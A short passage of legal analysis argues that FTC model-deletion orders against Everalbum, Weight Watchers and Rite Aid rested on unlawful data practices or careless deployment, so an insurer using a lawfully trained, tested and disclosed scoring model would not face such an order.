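No regulator appears to have ordered a company to delete a lawfully built model merely because someone used it for a new purpose. The FTC objected to how Everalbum and Weight Watchers obtained or used people's data, and to Rite Aid's careless use of a system that harmed its customers. An insurer that bought a lawfully trained sorter, tested it and told applicants about the scoring would have done none of these things.
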